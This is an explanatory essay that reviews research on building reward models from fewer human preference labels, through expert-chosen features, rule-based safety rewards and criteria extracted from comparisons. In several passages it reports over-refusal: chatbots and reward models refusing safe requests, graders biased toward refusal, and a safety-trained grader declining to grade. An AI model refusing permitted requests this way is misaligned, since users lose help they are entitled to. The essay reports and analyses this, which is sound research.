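The first two results are practically ties. The Flipkart result is hard to attribute to chance, because it comes from far more products and the margin is wide. Overall, the 940 comparisons probably improved the summaries, but by less than the features and the grader already had without those comparisons.

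The paper reports two hallucination scores for the plain-average policy on the Amazon products, 3.09 in the main text and 3.99 in the appendix. The final policy scores 4.07 on this feature, the most influential one, so the gap is 0.98 with the first figure and 0.08 with the second. The appendix figure is more in line with the plain-average policy's other scores, so the main text makes the comparisons look more valuable than they were. Even the correct score would be weak evidence of quality, because it comes from the same grader that supplied the reward.

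### Where the 21-fold saving comes from

Nath and colleagues state that their method cuts the number of preference labels by a factor of more than 21. They explain in a footnote that this compares their 940 labels with the smallest public preference dataset, which has about 20,000 comparisons and is not about review summaries.

The factor is therefore a ratio of two dataset sizes. It doesn't show how many labels the method saves, because the paper reports neither a preference accuracy nor the number of comparisons a baseline would need. Nath and colleagues left out an ordinary raw-text reward model because, they say, it needs huge amounts of preference data, and they argue that the omission doesn't affect their conclusions. That is reasonable for the conclusion that 940 comparisons can improve a summariser, but not for the claimed saving, which depends on how much data the ordinary model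 needs.

The real factor could be smaller or larger. Review summaries are a narrow task on which the annotators agreed fairly well, so a raw-text model might have needed 5,000 comparisons instead of 20,000, which would make the reduction about fivefold. The small network may also have needed fewer than 940 comparisons. Nath and colleagues did not refit it on smaller portions of the data or report how often it picks the same summary as the annotators. If 200 comparisons would have done as well, the reduction from 5,000 would be 25-fold.

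The policy trained directly on the 940 comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes closest to the missing baseline. It did worse than even the supervised policy. Its summaries of the Amazon products averaged 138 words, against 82 for the final policy. The annotators' preferred summaries were longer than the rejected ones, so DPO may have mainly taught the policy to write longer summaries.

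But the DPO result doesn't show that the expert-chosen features reduced the number of labels needed. DPO learned only from the pairs that annotators had compared, while the fitted network could score all of Mistral's summaries, and those scores could train the policy. A raw-text reward model would have had the same advantage. Training one on the 940 comparisons and testing both reward models on held-out pairs would have shown how much the features contributed.

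Nath and colleagues study one domain and leave others to future work. They warn that an off-the-shelf grader may not score features as well in other domains and may need fine-tuning.

### Fourteen features for general conversation

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of open-ended conversation, directly compares this approach with a standard reward model. The researchers wrote 13 features for replies, including helpfulness, factuality, enough detail, readability and whether the reply is too long. A grader scores each from 1 to 10, and the reply's length is a fourteenth feature. As in the review work, the researchers reversed the scales for negative properties such as bias so that a high score is always good.

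The reward is a weighted sum of 14 feature scores. Go and colleagues first rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a feature with widely spread scores does not dominate. For each comparison, they subtract one reply's scores from the other's, and they fit the weights by logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry model applied to these differences. A penalty on large weights keeps the weights of unimportant features small.

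They drew 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared an AI assistant's replies, and another 20,000 from the Reddit dataset SHP. They used two graders, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model, also starting from Flan-T5-XL, on the same data as the feature models.

In the test of the reward models, a small language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. Claude 2, a language model which had not scored the features, then compared each selected reply with one drawn at random from the same 16. A reward model that selected replies at random would win about half of these comparisons.

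| What picked the reply | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, GPT-3.5 as grader | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 features, Flan-T5-XL as grader | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model, Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Standard reward model trained on larger datasets | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which share a base model and training data. On HH-RLHF, the feature-based reward did 15 points better, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, it did less than two points better, which is well within the noise. GPT-3.5 did better on both datasets, though its figures come from a single trial and the other models' figures come from ten.

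The last row weakens the case for expert-chosen features when a team can afford many labels. For each dataset, Go and colleagues also tested a raw-text model from outside the study, trained on a larger and more varied set of comparisons. These models beat the Flan-T5-XL features on both datasets and roughly matched the GPT-3.5 features on HH-RLHF. This pattern fits the theory's crossing curves, but it is only suggestive because the outside models also have a different architecture.

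Claude 2 was prompted to rate replies for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, each of which closely matches one of the 13 features. This may have favored the reward built from those features, regardless of what people would have preferred. Go and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human judges as a limitation. The results for the 23 prompted features in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* are better evidence about agreement with human choices. Those features came close to a standard model but did not beat it.

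### How much of this comes from the grader

A further test in the appendix separates the value of the feature list from the value of the grader. Go and colleagues cut the list down and measured the HH-RLHF win rate again with Flan-T5-XL as the grader:

| Features used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness only) | 70.7% |
| 3 | 71.5% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 10 | 73.5% |
| 14 | 74.2% |

A reward model built on a single question, how helpful the reply is, reached 70.7%. It has only one weight, and any positive weight puts the 16 replies in the same order, so it needs practically no human comparisons. It still did 12 points better than a standard reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Adding the other 13 features raised the score by 3.5 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference.

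Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset may be too small for a standard model to perform reliably, while the grader draws on what it learned in its own training. If so, most of the advantage came from using a language model as the grader, and splitting its judgment into parts added less. The review-summary results are consistent with this, since an unweighted average of the grader's scores gave more than half of the improvement. Before paying experts for a list of features, a shop should test how well its grader does with one question about overall quality.

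Better graders also gave better rewards. Go and colleagues tried versions of Flan-T5 from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and the win rate rose steadily with size. The exact wording of the feature descriptions mattered less. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased them all, the win rate went from 74.2% to 71.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Fitting 14 weights also seems to require only a modest number of comparisons. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate samples of between 100 and 10,000 comparisons. Above about 500, the two feature models gave consistent scores, while standard reward models remained much less consistent, especially on small samples. Two consistent models can still make the same mistakes, but the result suggests that for a team with a list of this length, more labels will barely improve the weights after the first several hundred.

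### Reading the weights

Proponents of feature models often point out that people can inspect the weights. The two graders in the conversation study show how careful a reader has to be. These are some of the weights that they produced from the same HH-RLHF data:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
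| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of weights is only about 0.27 over all 14 features, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent apart from a few features, and detail and factuality do agree well. The same people made the comparisons in both cases, so the differences come from the graders.

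Overlap between features is a likely cause of the negative weight on readability. Most of the 14 scores rise and fall together. For example, a helpful reply usually also considers the user's context. When two features carry nearly the same information, the fit can put the weight on either one and predict almost equally well. The negative weight may only correct for something that another score has already counted, so it doesn't show that people dislike readable replies.

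A shop should therefore refit the weights whenever it changes the grader, even if the features and comparisons stay the same. Before telling a product manager that shoppers care more about accuracy than coverage, it should also merge features that overlap heavily, or check that the ranking stays the same with a different grader.

### Training the grader as well

If a general-purpose grader scores the features poorly, a team can train a model to produce them. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) does this with a concept bottleneck, a network that must convert its input into scores on named concepts before making a prediction. The ten concepts, which include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, serve as the features.

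The model has two parts. The first uses a language model's internal representation of the prompt and reply to estimate the ten concept scores and the uncertainty of each estimate. The second uses only the prompt to set a weight for each concept. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Because the weights depend on the prompt, correctness can count more for a factual question than for a poem. A fixed weighted sum doesn't allow this, but the added flexibility gives the model more to learn.

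Training such a model takes a new kind of label. For a given pair of replies, an annotator has to say which one is more correct, or which one is easier to read. Labelling ten concepts for every pair would cost far more than one overall judgement per pair. Laguna and colleagues therefore let the model choose which concept labels to buy, 320 at a time. Their best rule looks for labels with a high expected information gain. These are the cases where different plausible versions of the model each give a confident answer but contradict each other, so that a label will settle the dispute. (The printed formula for this rule also has its two terms in the wrong order.)

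Laguna and colleagues tested the approach on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four replies each. Choosing labels by information gain improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing them at random, but preference accuracy stayed about the same under every selection rule. They present this as a success because the model became easier to interpret without losing accuracy. The result is disappointing for a team that wants to use fewer comparisons, since more accurate concept scores did not lead to better predictions of the preferred reply.

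The result is more disappointing because the set-up favoured the method. GPT-4o supplied all the concept labels, and the researchers computed each preference label as a weighted sum of them, so the approximation floor was practically zero. The experiment also involved no human comparisons, so it can't show a saving in human labels. But it shows that spending extra money to choose feature labels well can fail to improve the quantity that matters.

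The gain in concept accuracy disappeared when Laguna and colleagues replaced the representations from Llama-2-7B with those from the newer Llama-3-8B. The newer model's representations already lined up closely with the concepts, and further concept labels helped little or not at all. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was trained on UltraFeedback, since the dataset came out before the model's training data ended. If so, the result is an artefact of the benchmark, and concept labels could still help a team whose data is private. Or the newer model may simply be better at recognising helpful and correct answers, in which case a team with a recent model may not need concept labels at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a team can easily do so by testing an untrained grader on a small set of its own labelled summaries, which are not in any public model's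 training data.

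## Turning written rules into a reward

A feature model still needs comparisons to determine how much each feature counts, but sometimes a written policy already specifies this. For example, an AI company may have a document that lists the requests its chatbot should refuse and describes how a refusal should sound. If a grader can check replies against that document, the company doesn't have to pay annotators to express the same policy through comparisons.

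In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned a chatbot safety policy into a reward and added it to an ordinary reward model. They had found that annotators with vague instructions fall back on their own judgement. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this often means collecting the labels again.

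### Splitting the policy into propositions

The policy in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns every request to one of three response types:

- Comply: the chatbot answers in full. This includes requests that only look dangerous, such as asking it to classify a hateful post.
- Hard refusal: the chatbot apologises briefly, states that it can't help, and stops.
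- Soft refusal: the chatbot declines a request about self-harm, but acknowledges the user's distress and gently encourages them to seek help.

Mu and colleagues broke this policy into 21 propositions, or true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request or values" and "contains disallowed content". They did this because, in their experience, language models answer one narrow question more accurately than they rate a reply against a long policy.

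Rules then sort the combinations of answers into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the ideal reply is a short apology and a clear refusal, with nothing else. The same refusal with a reference to company policy is acceptable but flawed in style. A refusal that lectures the user is unacceptable, and a reply that contains the forbidden material is disallowed, whatever its other merits.

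For each proposition, the grader gives a probability of "yes", and these probabilities are the features. The probability of a class is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions. If a class had only three propositions, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90, the product would be about 0.84. The five products are then rescaled to add up to one. Including the class probabilities, a reply has 18 to 23 features, depending on its response type.

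### Tuning the grader on 518 completions

The grader needs a prompt for every proposition, and a badly worded prompt leads to wrong answers. Mu and colleagues therefore had a language model generate 518 test replies, or completions, and labelled by hand whether each proposition was true of each reply. They ran the grader on this set, reworded the prompts based on its mistakes, and repeated the process until accuracy was high.

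How high it could go depended on the grader's size:

| Grader | Training compute, relative to Large | Mean accuracy on the propositions |
|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The Large model is comparable in size to GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023. Random guessing would score 50%, so the smallest grader did worse than chance. Large's score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same completions used to measure it.

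Accuracy also varies erratically between propositions, which the averages don't show. The Small grader was right 94% of the time about whether a reply states that it can't comply, while Medium was right 29% of the time and Large 98%. Large was right only 83% of the time about whether a reply complies fully, but more than 99% of the time about insults and threats. A team should check each proposition separately rather than rely on a good average.

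Mu and colleagues used a grader trained to be helpful but not trained for safety, because it identified disallowed content more precisely. A safety-trained grader can also decline to grade. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to fill in a form about each of 200 prompts. It returned a valid form for 192 of them (96%) and wrote a refusal or a message of support for the other eight. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm, so the model failed on more than a third of the cases where the rules matter most.

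### Fitting the weights without annotators

To combine the features into one number, Mu and colleagues needed ranked replies, which their rules let them generate with a language model. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the model writes one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one reply that contains the forbidden material. The grader and other automatic filters check that each reply has the intended traits, and the model writes a new one if it doesn't. About 6,700 prompts produce around 27,000 replies, ranked without annotators.

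The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score r of an ordinary reward model:

total reward = r + w1·f1 + w2·f2 + … + wN·fN.

The ordinary model comes from human comparisons of how helpful replies are, with no unsafe requests among them. The fit leaves it unchanged and adjusts only the weights. For every pair in which the rules rank one reply above another, it reduces a hinge loss:

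loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply).

Suppose a user asks for malicious code. The ordinary reward model was trained on helpfulness alone, so it scores a good refusal at 0.2 and a harmful answer at 1.5. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. If the weighted features add 1.6 to the refusal and subtract 1.2 from the harmful answer, the totals become 1.8 and 0.3. The expression inside the brackets is 1 + 0.3 − 1.8 = −0.5, so the loss is 0.

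Once the better reply scores at least 1 higher than the other, the pair no longer affects the weights. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, never quite reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the scores further apart. That would be a drawback here, because very large rule terms would outweigh the ordinary model's score on everything the rules don't mention.

The rules already determine which reply is better. Fitting the weights only sets how large the rule terms must be to override the ordinary model's ranking when the two conflict, so the fitted weights add no information about what people prefer. Because the weights depend on the ordinary model, a developer who replaces that model should fit them again, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

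Fitting about 20 weights also takes little data. Mu and colleagues used all their prompts, but when they repeated the fit with fewer, about 300 prompts per category were enough to keep errors low. An error here means that the total reward puts a flawed reply above the ideal one:

| Grader | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
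| Medium | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The Medium grader got a quarter of the propositions wrong, yet its reward rarely ranked a worse response above the ideal refusal. The weights can probably compensate for a grader's consistent errors. They compensated less well on requests the chatbot should answer, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more of those requests.

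### How the rules compared with human safety data

The main experiment compared three policies of the Large size. One learned from helpfulness data alone. Another also learned from human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four replies to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The third used the rules in place of those ratings. Researchers on the team, who knew the policy well but not which model had written which reply, then judged the results:

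| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a low value in either column pulls it down. The rules had the best balance. Human data gave the safest model, but that model refused about one safe request in seven. F1 weights both kinds of mistake equally, so a company that considers one harmful answer worse than many needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human data.

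In the human evaluation, the model with rules led the model with no safety training by 1.3 points. That lead is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it doesn't establish a real difference. Other tests give better evidence that the rules had an effect. On 790 unsafe prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated safe 86% of the replies from the helpfulness-only model, 95% from the model with rules and 99% from the model with human data. On 198 safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the model with rules refused as rarely as the helpfulness-only model.

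The human data performed poorly partly because of a gap in how the annotators collected it. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues found that only a third of the safe prompts included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had little evidence that refusing could be wrong. They added refusals from a list of about 50, and all the published results use this corrected data. Better instructions from the start might have improved the human data's results further. The researchers consider this typical of the problem with labelled data, because a flaw may show up only after a full training run, and correcting it takes far longer than rewording a grader prompt.

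### How much depended on the fitted weights

Mu and colleagues ran many more variants with Medium policies. The scores below come from an automatic evaluation that used the same propositions as the reward, so they probably favour the rules somewhat. Two column heads in the paper's table of these results seem to be swapped, but this doesn't affect F1. Refusal style is the share of hard refusals with no faults.

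| Medium policy | F1 | Refusal style |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 89.9 | 0% |
| Full human safety data | 85.7 | 94% |
| Human safety data cut to 518 completions | 81.5 | 1% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.1 | 77% |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 93.1 | 3% |
| Rules, hand-set weights times ten | 92.9 | 68% |
| Imitating the ideal replies, no rule reward | 92.3 | 0% |
| Rule reward, no imitation | 92.2 | 62% |

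When the researchers cut the human data to 518 completions, the number they had labelled for the grader, the resulting policy did worse than one with no safety data. Banerjee and colleagues similarly found that a few hundred comparisons made a summariser worse. Mu and colleagues call the comparison at 518 completions a ballpark estimate, because annotators made one set of labels and the researchers made the other. The two sets also required different amounts of judgement, since an annotator gave each completion one rating, while a researcher answered a question about every relevant proposition.

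Fitting the weights contributed little to F1. In the hand-set version, the researchers gave an ideal reply 1 point, a reply with flawed style 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3 and a disallowed one −1. This required no fitting data, and its F1 was within a point of the fitted version's, a difference about the size of the standard error. Fitting mattered much more for style. The two-thirds-point gap between a perfect refusal and a flawed one was evidently too small to change the ordinary model's ranking. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten fixed most of this problem, but both hand-set versions refused more safe requests than the fitted one.

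The last two rows separate the effects of two uses of the same policy, imitation and the rule reward. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot had also learned to imitate the ideal replies from the generated data. Imitation alone accounted for more than half of the rise from 89.9 to 94.1, without a rule reward, but it produced no lasting improvement in refusal style. A team with a clear policy could try imitation first, since it takes fewer resources.

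Rules can also correct a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. In the study, a policy trained with one such model scored 87.7. Adding the rules raised the score to 94.2 without any relabeling. For a company that often changes its safety policy, not having to relabel after each change may be worth more than the labeling saved in the first round.

### The human work that remained

The researchers labelled 518 completions, while annotators would have rated about 27,000 if they rated four replies for each of the 6,700 prompts. That would be a 52-fold reduction in labels, with a higher F1. However, each completion required several yes-or-no judgements, because between 13 and 18 propositions apply to a reply, depending on the response type. If the researchers answered only the relevant ones, they made about 7,600 judgements, and the reduction is about three and a half times. The reduction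 in human effort is probably between these two figures, since a yes-or-no question takes less thought than a rating, and the annotators also had to obtain the replies they rated.

The ordinary reward model is still trained on a large human dataset. When the researchers combined the human safety data with the helpfulness comparisons, the safety data made up only about 1% of the total, and the rules replaced only that 1%. A team that starts with no reward model can't expect to train a good chatbot from 518 labels, but a team that already has one can adapt it to a new policy with roughly that many.

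Experts also had to write the policy. Mu and colleagues assume the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on it, and they leave that work outside the study. Both methods share part of this work, because annotators need detailed instructions too. Collecting human data also involved auditing the labels weekly and writing new instructions when the audits found gaps. The rules additionally require turning each instruction into a proposition, writing a prompt for it and checking the grader. Unlike ordinary annotation, this extra work is done mostly by people who know the policy well.

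### Rules with human labels, and rules as labellers

Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot that looks up information, relied on people where OpenAI used a grader. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules and asked raters about one rule at a time. They used the yes-or-no answers to train a model that estimates whether a reply breaks a given rule, then combined its output with an ordinary preference reward during reinforcement learning. People who deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and results were weaker for rules with less data.

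Sparrow's rules made each human judgement more specific, but the project still needed many judgements. It collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations, according to Mu and colleagues. Adding a rule to Sparrow requires a new batch of human labels, while adding one to OpenAI's system requires a new prompt and enough labels to check the grader. The accuracy table suggests why the change came when it did, since with a grader that is right 68% or 75% of the time, human labels would still have been safer for many rules.

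*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to produce preference labels. GPT-4 proposed 400 safety rules, and the team kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of replies, a small model called the Rule Adapter picks five of these rules. It is trained to choose rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the replies differ most, because a rule that both replies satisfy can't help decide between them. Llama3-70B then scores both replies on the five rules, and the reply with the higher average is labelled as preferred. The labelled pairs train a reward model that reads raw text in the usual way.

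With 1,000 such pairs, Li and colleagues raised a reward model's score on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, from 92.7 to 95.1. That was the highest safety score on the leaderboard at the time. No annotator labelled the pairs, but Li and colleagues used them only to adjust an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had already learned from a large preference dataset. Training the Rule Adapter also took a lot of computing. Six language models answered about 5,000 prompts, and Llama3-70B rated the answers on all 100 rules, which comes to as many as three million ratings.

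The gain came mostly from choosing the right rules. Using five random rules for each pair gave a score of 93.3, and using all 100 rules gave 93.9. GPT-4 scored 93.4 when it labelled the pairs directly, without rules. The test has 740 prompts, so the chosen rules' lead over GPT-4's direct labels amounts to about a dozen prompts.

Li and colleagues also compared rules with people. They took pairs from HH-RLHF, the public dataset of assistant replies, and trained the same starting model either on the original human labels or on labels from the rules:

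| Pairs | Overall, human labels | Overall, rule labels | Safe prompts, human labels | Safe prompts, rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 91.6 |
| 2,000 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| 5,000 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 89.6 |

The rules do better overall but worse on every row for safe prompts, where the reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal. Prompts that call for a refusal make up two thirds of the test, so leaning towards refusal raises the overall score. The starting model had scored 96.4 on the safe prompts. The drift probably happened because refusing is an easy way to satisfy nearly any safety rule. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, the human data caused needless refusals and the rules prevented them, because the policy explicitly called refusing a safe request a fault. Whether rules make a chatbot overcautious seems to depend on whether they include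 such a statement.

The human labels in this test also failed to raise the model's score above its starting point at any size, so they were a weak baseline. Labels from annotators who had seen the 100 rules would have been a fairer comparison.

### What yes-or-no answers leave out

A developer can trace a bad label to its source when every step from answers to ranking is explicit. Lyu and Rahmani made these steps more explicit than OpenAI did. Their grader answers questions about ten attributes of a prompt and reply, and eight hand-written rules turn the answers into a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". A fixed order of verdicts then produces the preference label. They used a program to prove that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts, and found that 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers fall under no rule, in which case the system gives no label.

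The grader's answers can still be wrong. On the 200 prompts, Lyu and Rahmani compared them with the most common answer among six human raters. Where the grader returned a valid form, agreement ranged from 76% on whether a request asks for step-by-step instructions to 100% on whether it has a fictional setting. The errors on step-by-step instructions were all false positives. The grader marked 43 prompts as asking for them when the raters did not, and it missed none. The rules class any substantive answer to a request for steps on a sensitive topic as harmful compliance, the worst verdict, so this bias would push a chatbot towards refusing.

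The verdicts are also coarse. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the reply explains how to call a locksmith. If the grader marks the topic as illegal activity and the reply as substantive, the rules rate the locksmith advice as badly as instructions for stealing a car. This is another approximation floor, because no attribute distinguishes a harmful answer from a safe alternative, and checking the logic of the rules can't add one.

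OpenAI's later design addresses this problem by scoring degrees of harm. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward used for GPT-5. It has two parts, both between 0 and 1. The safety score s measures how well a reply keeps to the written policy for its category. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked, and also if it declines but offers a useful alternative. The final reward is their product:

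reward = h · s.

Suppose a user asks for detailed instructions on firing a pyrotechnic charge. A complete answer might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A blunt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that directs the user to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The chatbot learns to give the most useful reply that the policy permits, instead of choosing between answering and refusing.

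Multiplying also prevents a high helpfulness score from outweighing a severe violation, which can happen with a weighted sum. In the earlier example, the rule terms gave the refusal 1.6 and the harmful answer −1.2. If the ordinary model had scored the harmful answer at 4.0 instead of 1.5, its total would have been 2.8, higher than the refusal's 1.8. With a product, a reply whose safety score is 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. This makes a grader's mistakes more serious, because a good reply that the grader wrongly marks as a severe violation also gets 0.

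Yuan and colleagues tested the design by comparing two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained with the new reward. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies as safe, against 87% for the other, and found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. The experiment compares two ways of training for safety, so it doesn't measure how many labels the new reward saves. It does show that a better reward may require a new policy as well as a new formula. The old policy on wrongdoing was based on whether the user was seeking advice for it. Experts rewrote it to focus on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, which a grader can judge by degree.

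### Tasks whose quality resists rules

Safety refusals suit this method unusually well because a reply either contains an apology or doesn't, and the company decides what counts as correct. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as producing a high-quality essay. A team could list propositions such as "has a thesis" and "gives evidence for each claim", but a dull essay can satisfy all of them, and a policy trained against the list may learn to write dull essays.

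The researchers reply that a team can combine rules with human comparisons. Rules can enforce the parts of the task that are easy to state, such as a ban on slang, while comparisons teach the rest, such as whether an essay is coherent. The safety experiment did this for requests that the chatbot should answer. The rules penalised refusals and other obvious faults, and the ordinary reward model judged the answer's quality. General ability hardly fell. The policy with rules scored 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 75.9% for the helpfulness-only policy. When the researchers removed the ordinary model's score from the safety prompts, F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7, a small drop in the expected direction.

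Combining rules with an ordinary reward model avoids the error that a pure rule system can't get below, but the model still needs enough comparisons to learn the qualities that the rules don't cover. Suppose a shop collects 1,000 pairs of review summaries, and in 400 of them only one summary contains an invented claim. A rule that always ranks that summary lower settles those 400 pairs, leaving 600 for annotators. This reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of about 1.7. If the rule settled 900 pairs, the factor would be 10. Before writing rules, the shop can estimate the share of pairs they would settle by asking an expert to mark which of a hundred pairs an existing guideline would decide.

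Annotators should label the pairs that no guideline decides. Some of their choices may follow a pattern that the experts didn't think to write down, and a language model can sometimes extract that pattern as a new rule.

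## Extracting criteria from a small set of comparisons

A developer who can't get criteria from experts can look for them in the comparisons. A language model reads pairs of outputs and the annotator's choices, proposes criteria that would explain those choices, and keeps the ones that lead a grader to the same choices. Language models already contain a lot of information about what people like in a text, so a few dozen comparisons may be enough. This prior information also makes the results hard to interpret, because a grader that does well might have done almost as well without the comparisons.

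### From one pair to one criterion

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method called Auto-Rubric, which works without training any model:

1. A language model reads a prompt, two answers and the label, and proposes criteria that would explain the label.
2. A grader applies those criteria to the same pair and picks a winner.
3. If the grader picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and the grader tries again, up to ten times.
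4. After every ten pairs, a program merges the new criteria with the old ones and drops those that add nothing. At the end, a model sorts the survivors under five headings.

Suppose a shop shows an annotator two summaries of headphone reviews. Summary A reads "Good sound, but many buyers say the hinge snaps within three months." Summary B reads "Buyers like the sound, comfort, battery and colour, though some had problems." The annotator picks A. The model first generates the criterion "covers more aspects of the product", but a grader using it picks B because B names four aspects. The model then generates "if reviewers report a fault, states what breaks and when". With this criterion the grader picks A, matching the annotator's choice, so the criterion is added to the pool.

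Another pair may yield "names specific defects", which is nearly the same thing. To catch such repeats, the program turns each criterion into a text embedding and measures how much ground a set of m criteria covers:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)).

The columns of E are the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance of 0.5. If each embedding has length one, two unrelated criteria give C = 1.10. Adding an exact copy of one of them lowers C to 1.07, so the program leaves the copy out.

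The search ends when new batches stop raising C. On HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human comparisons, it ended after seven batches, or 70 comparisons, with about 60 criteria. The criteria had stopped becoming more varied by then, but accuracy may stop improving at a different point. The formula also causes some of the levelling-off, because at this tolerance C can never exceed 2, even if every new criterion is unrelated to all the others.

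### Seventy comparisons against 26 million

With these criteria, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a four-choice successor to RewardBench. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same base, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues say their method used about 370,000 times less data.

Their other baselines put that number in a different light. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks for three graders:

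| Guidance for the grader | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Five labelled comparisons in the prompt | 79.3 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
| Hand-written prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark | 82.3 | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.5 | 83.5 | 87.8 |
| Auto-Rubric, human labels | 84.6 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Auto-Rubric, GPT-4 labels | 84.4 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

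The Skywork model averaged 82.0 on the same benchmarks, so Qwen3-8B practically matched it without a single comparison. By the logic of the 370,000-fold claim, the saving would then be infinite. What the two numbers mainly compare is a modern language model that can reason about two answers with a reward model that returns one score. (Another Skywork model of similar size, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 90.9, more than Claude did with the extracted criteria.)

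The 70 comparisons probably account for part of the last few points. The extracted criteria raised the average by 2.5 to 3.8 points over no guidance and by 1.1 to 3.3 points over the hand-written prompt, which needed no comparisons. On RewardBench 2 alone, the hand-written prompt scored 83.2 with Qwen3-32B, against 82.3 for the extracted criteria. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that also derives principles from preferences, came within 0.2 points of Auto-Rubric with the smallest grader.

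Showing the grader five labelled comparisons directly made it worse in all three cases, so turning comparisons into written criteria seems to help in a way that raw examples don't. Criteria from GPT-4's choices did nearly as well as criteria from people's choices. This may be only because both sets led the model to the same general ideas about good answers, so a shop may still need human labels. The benchmarks test general conversation, reasoning and safety, not whether 70 comparisons would capture the tastes of one shop's customers.

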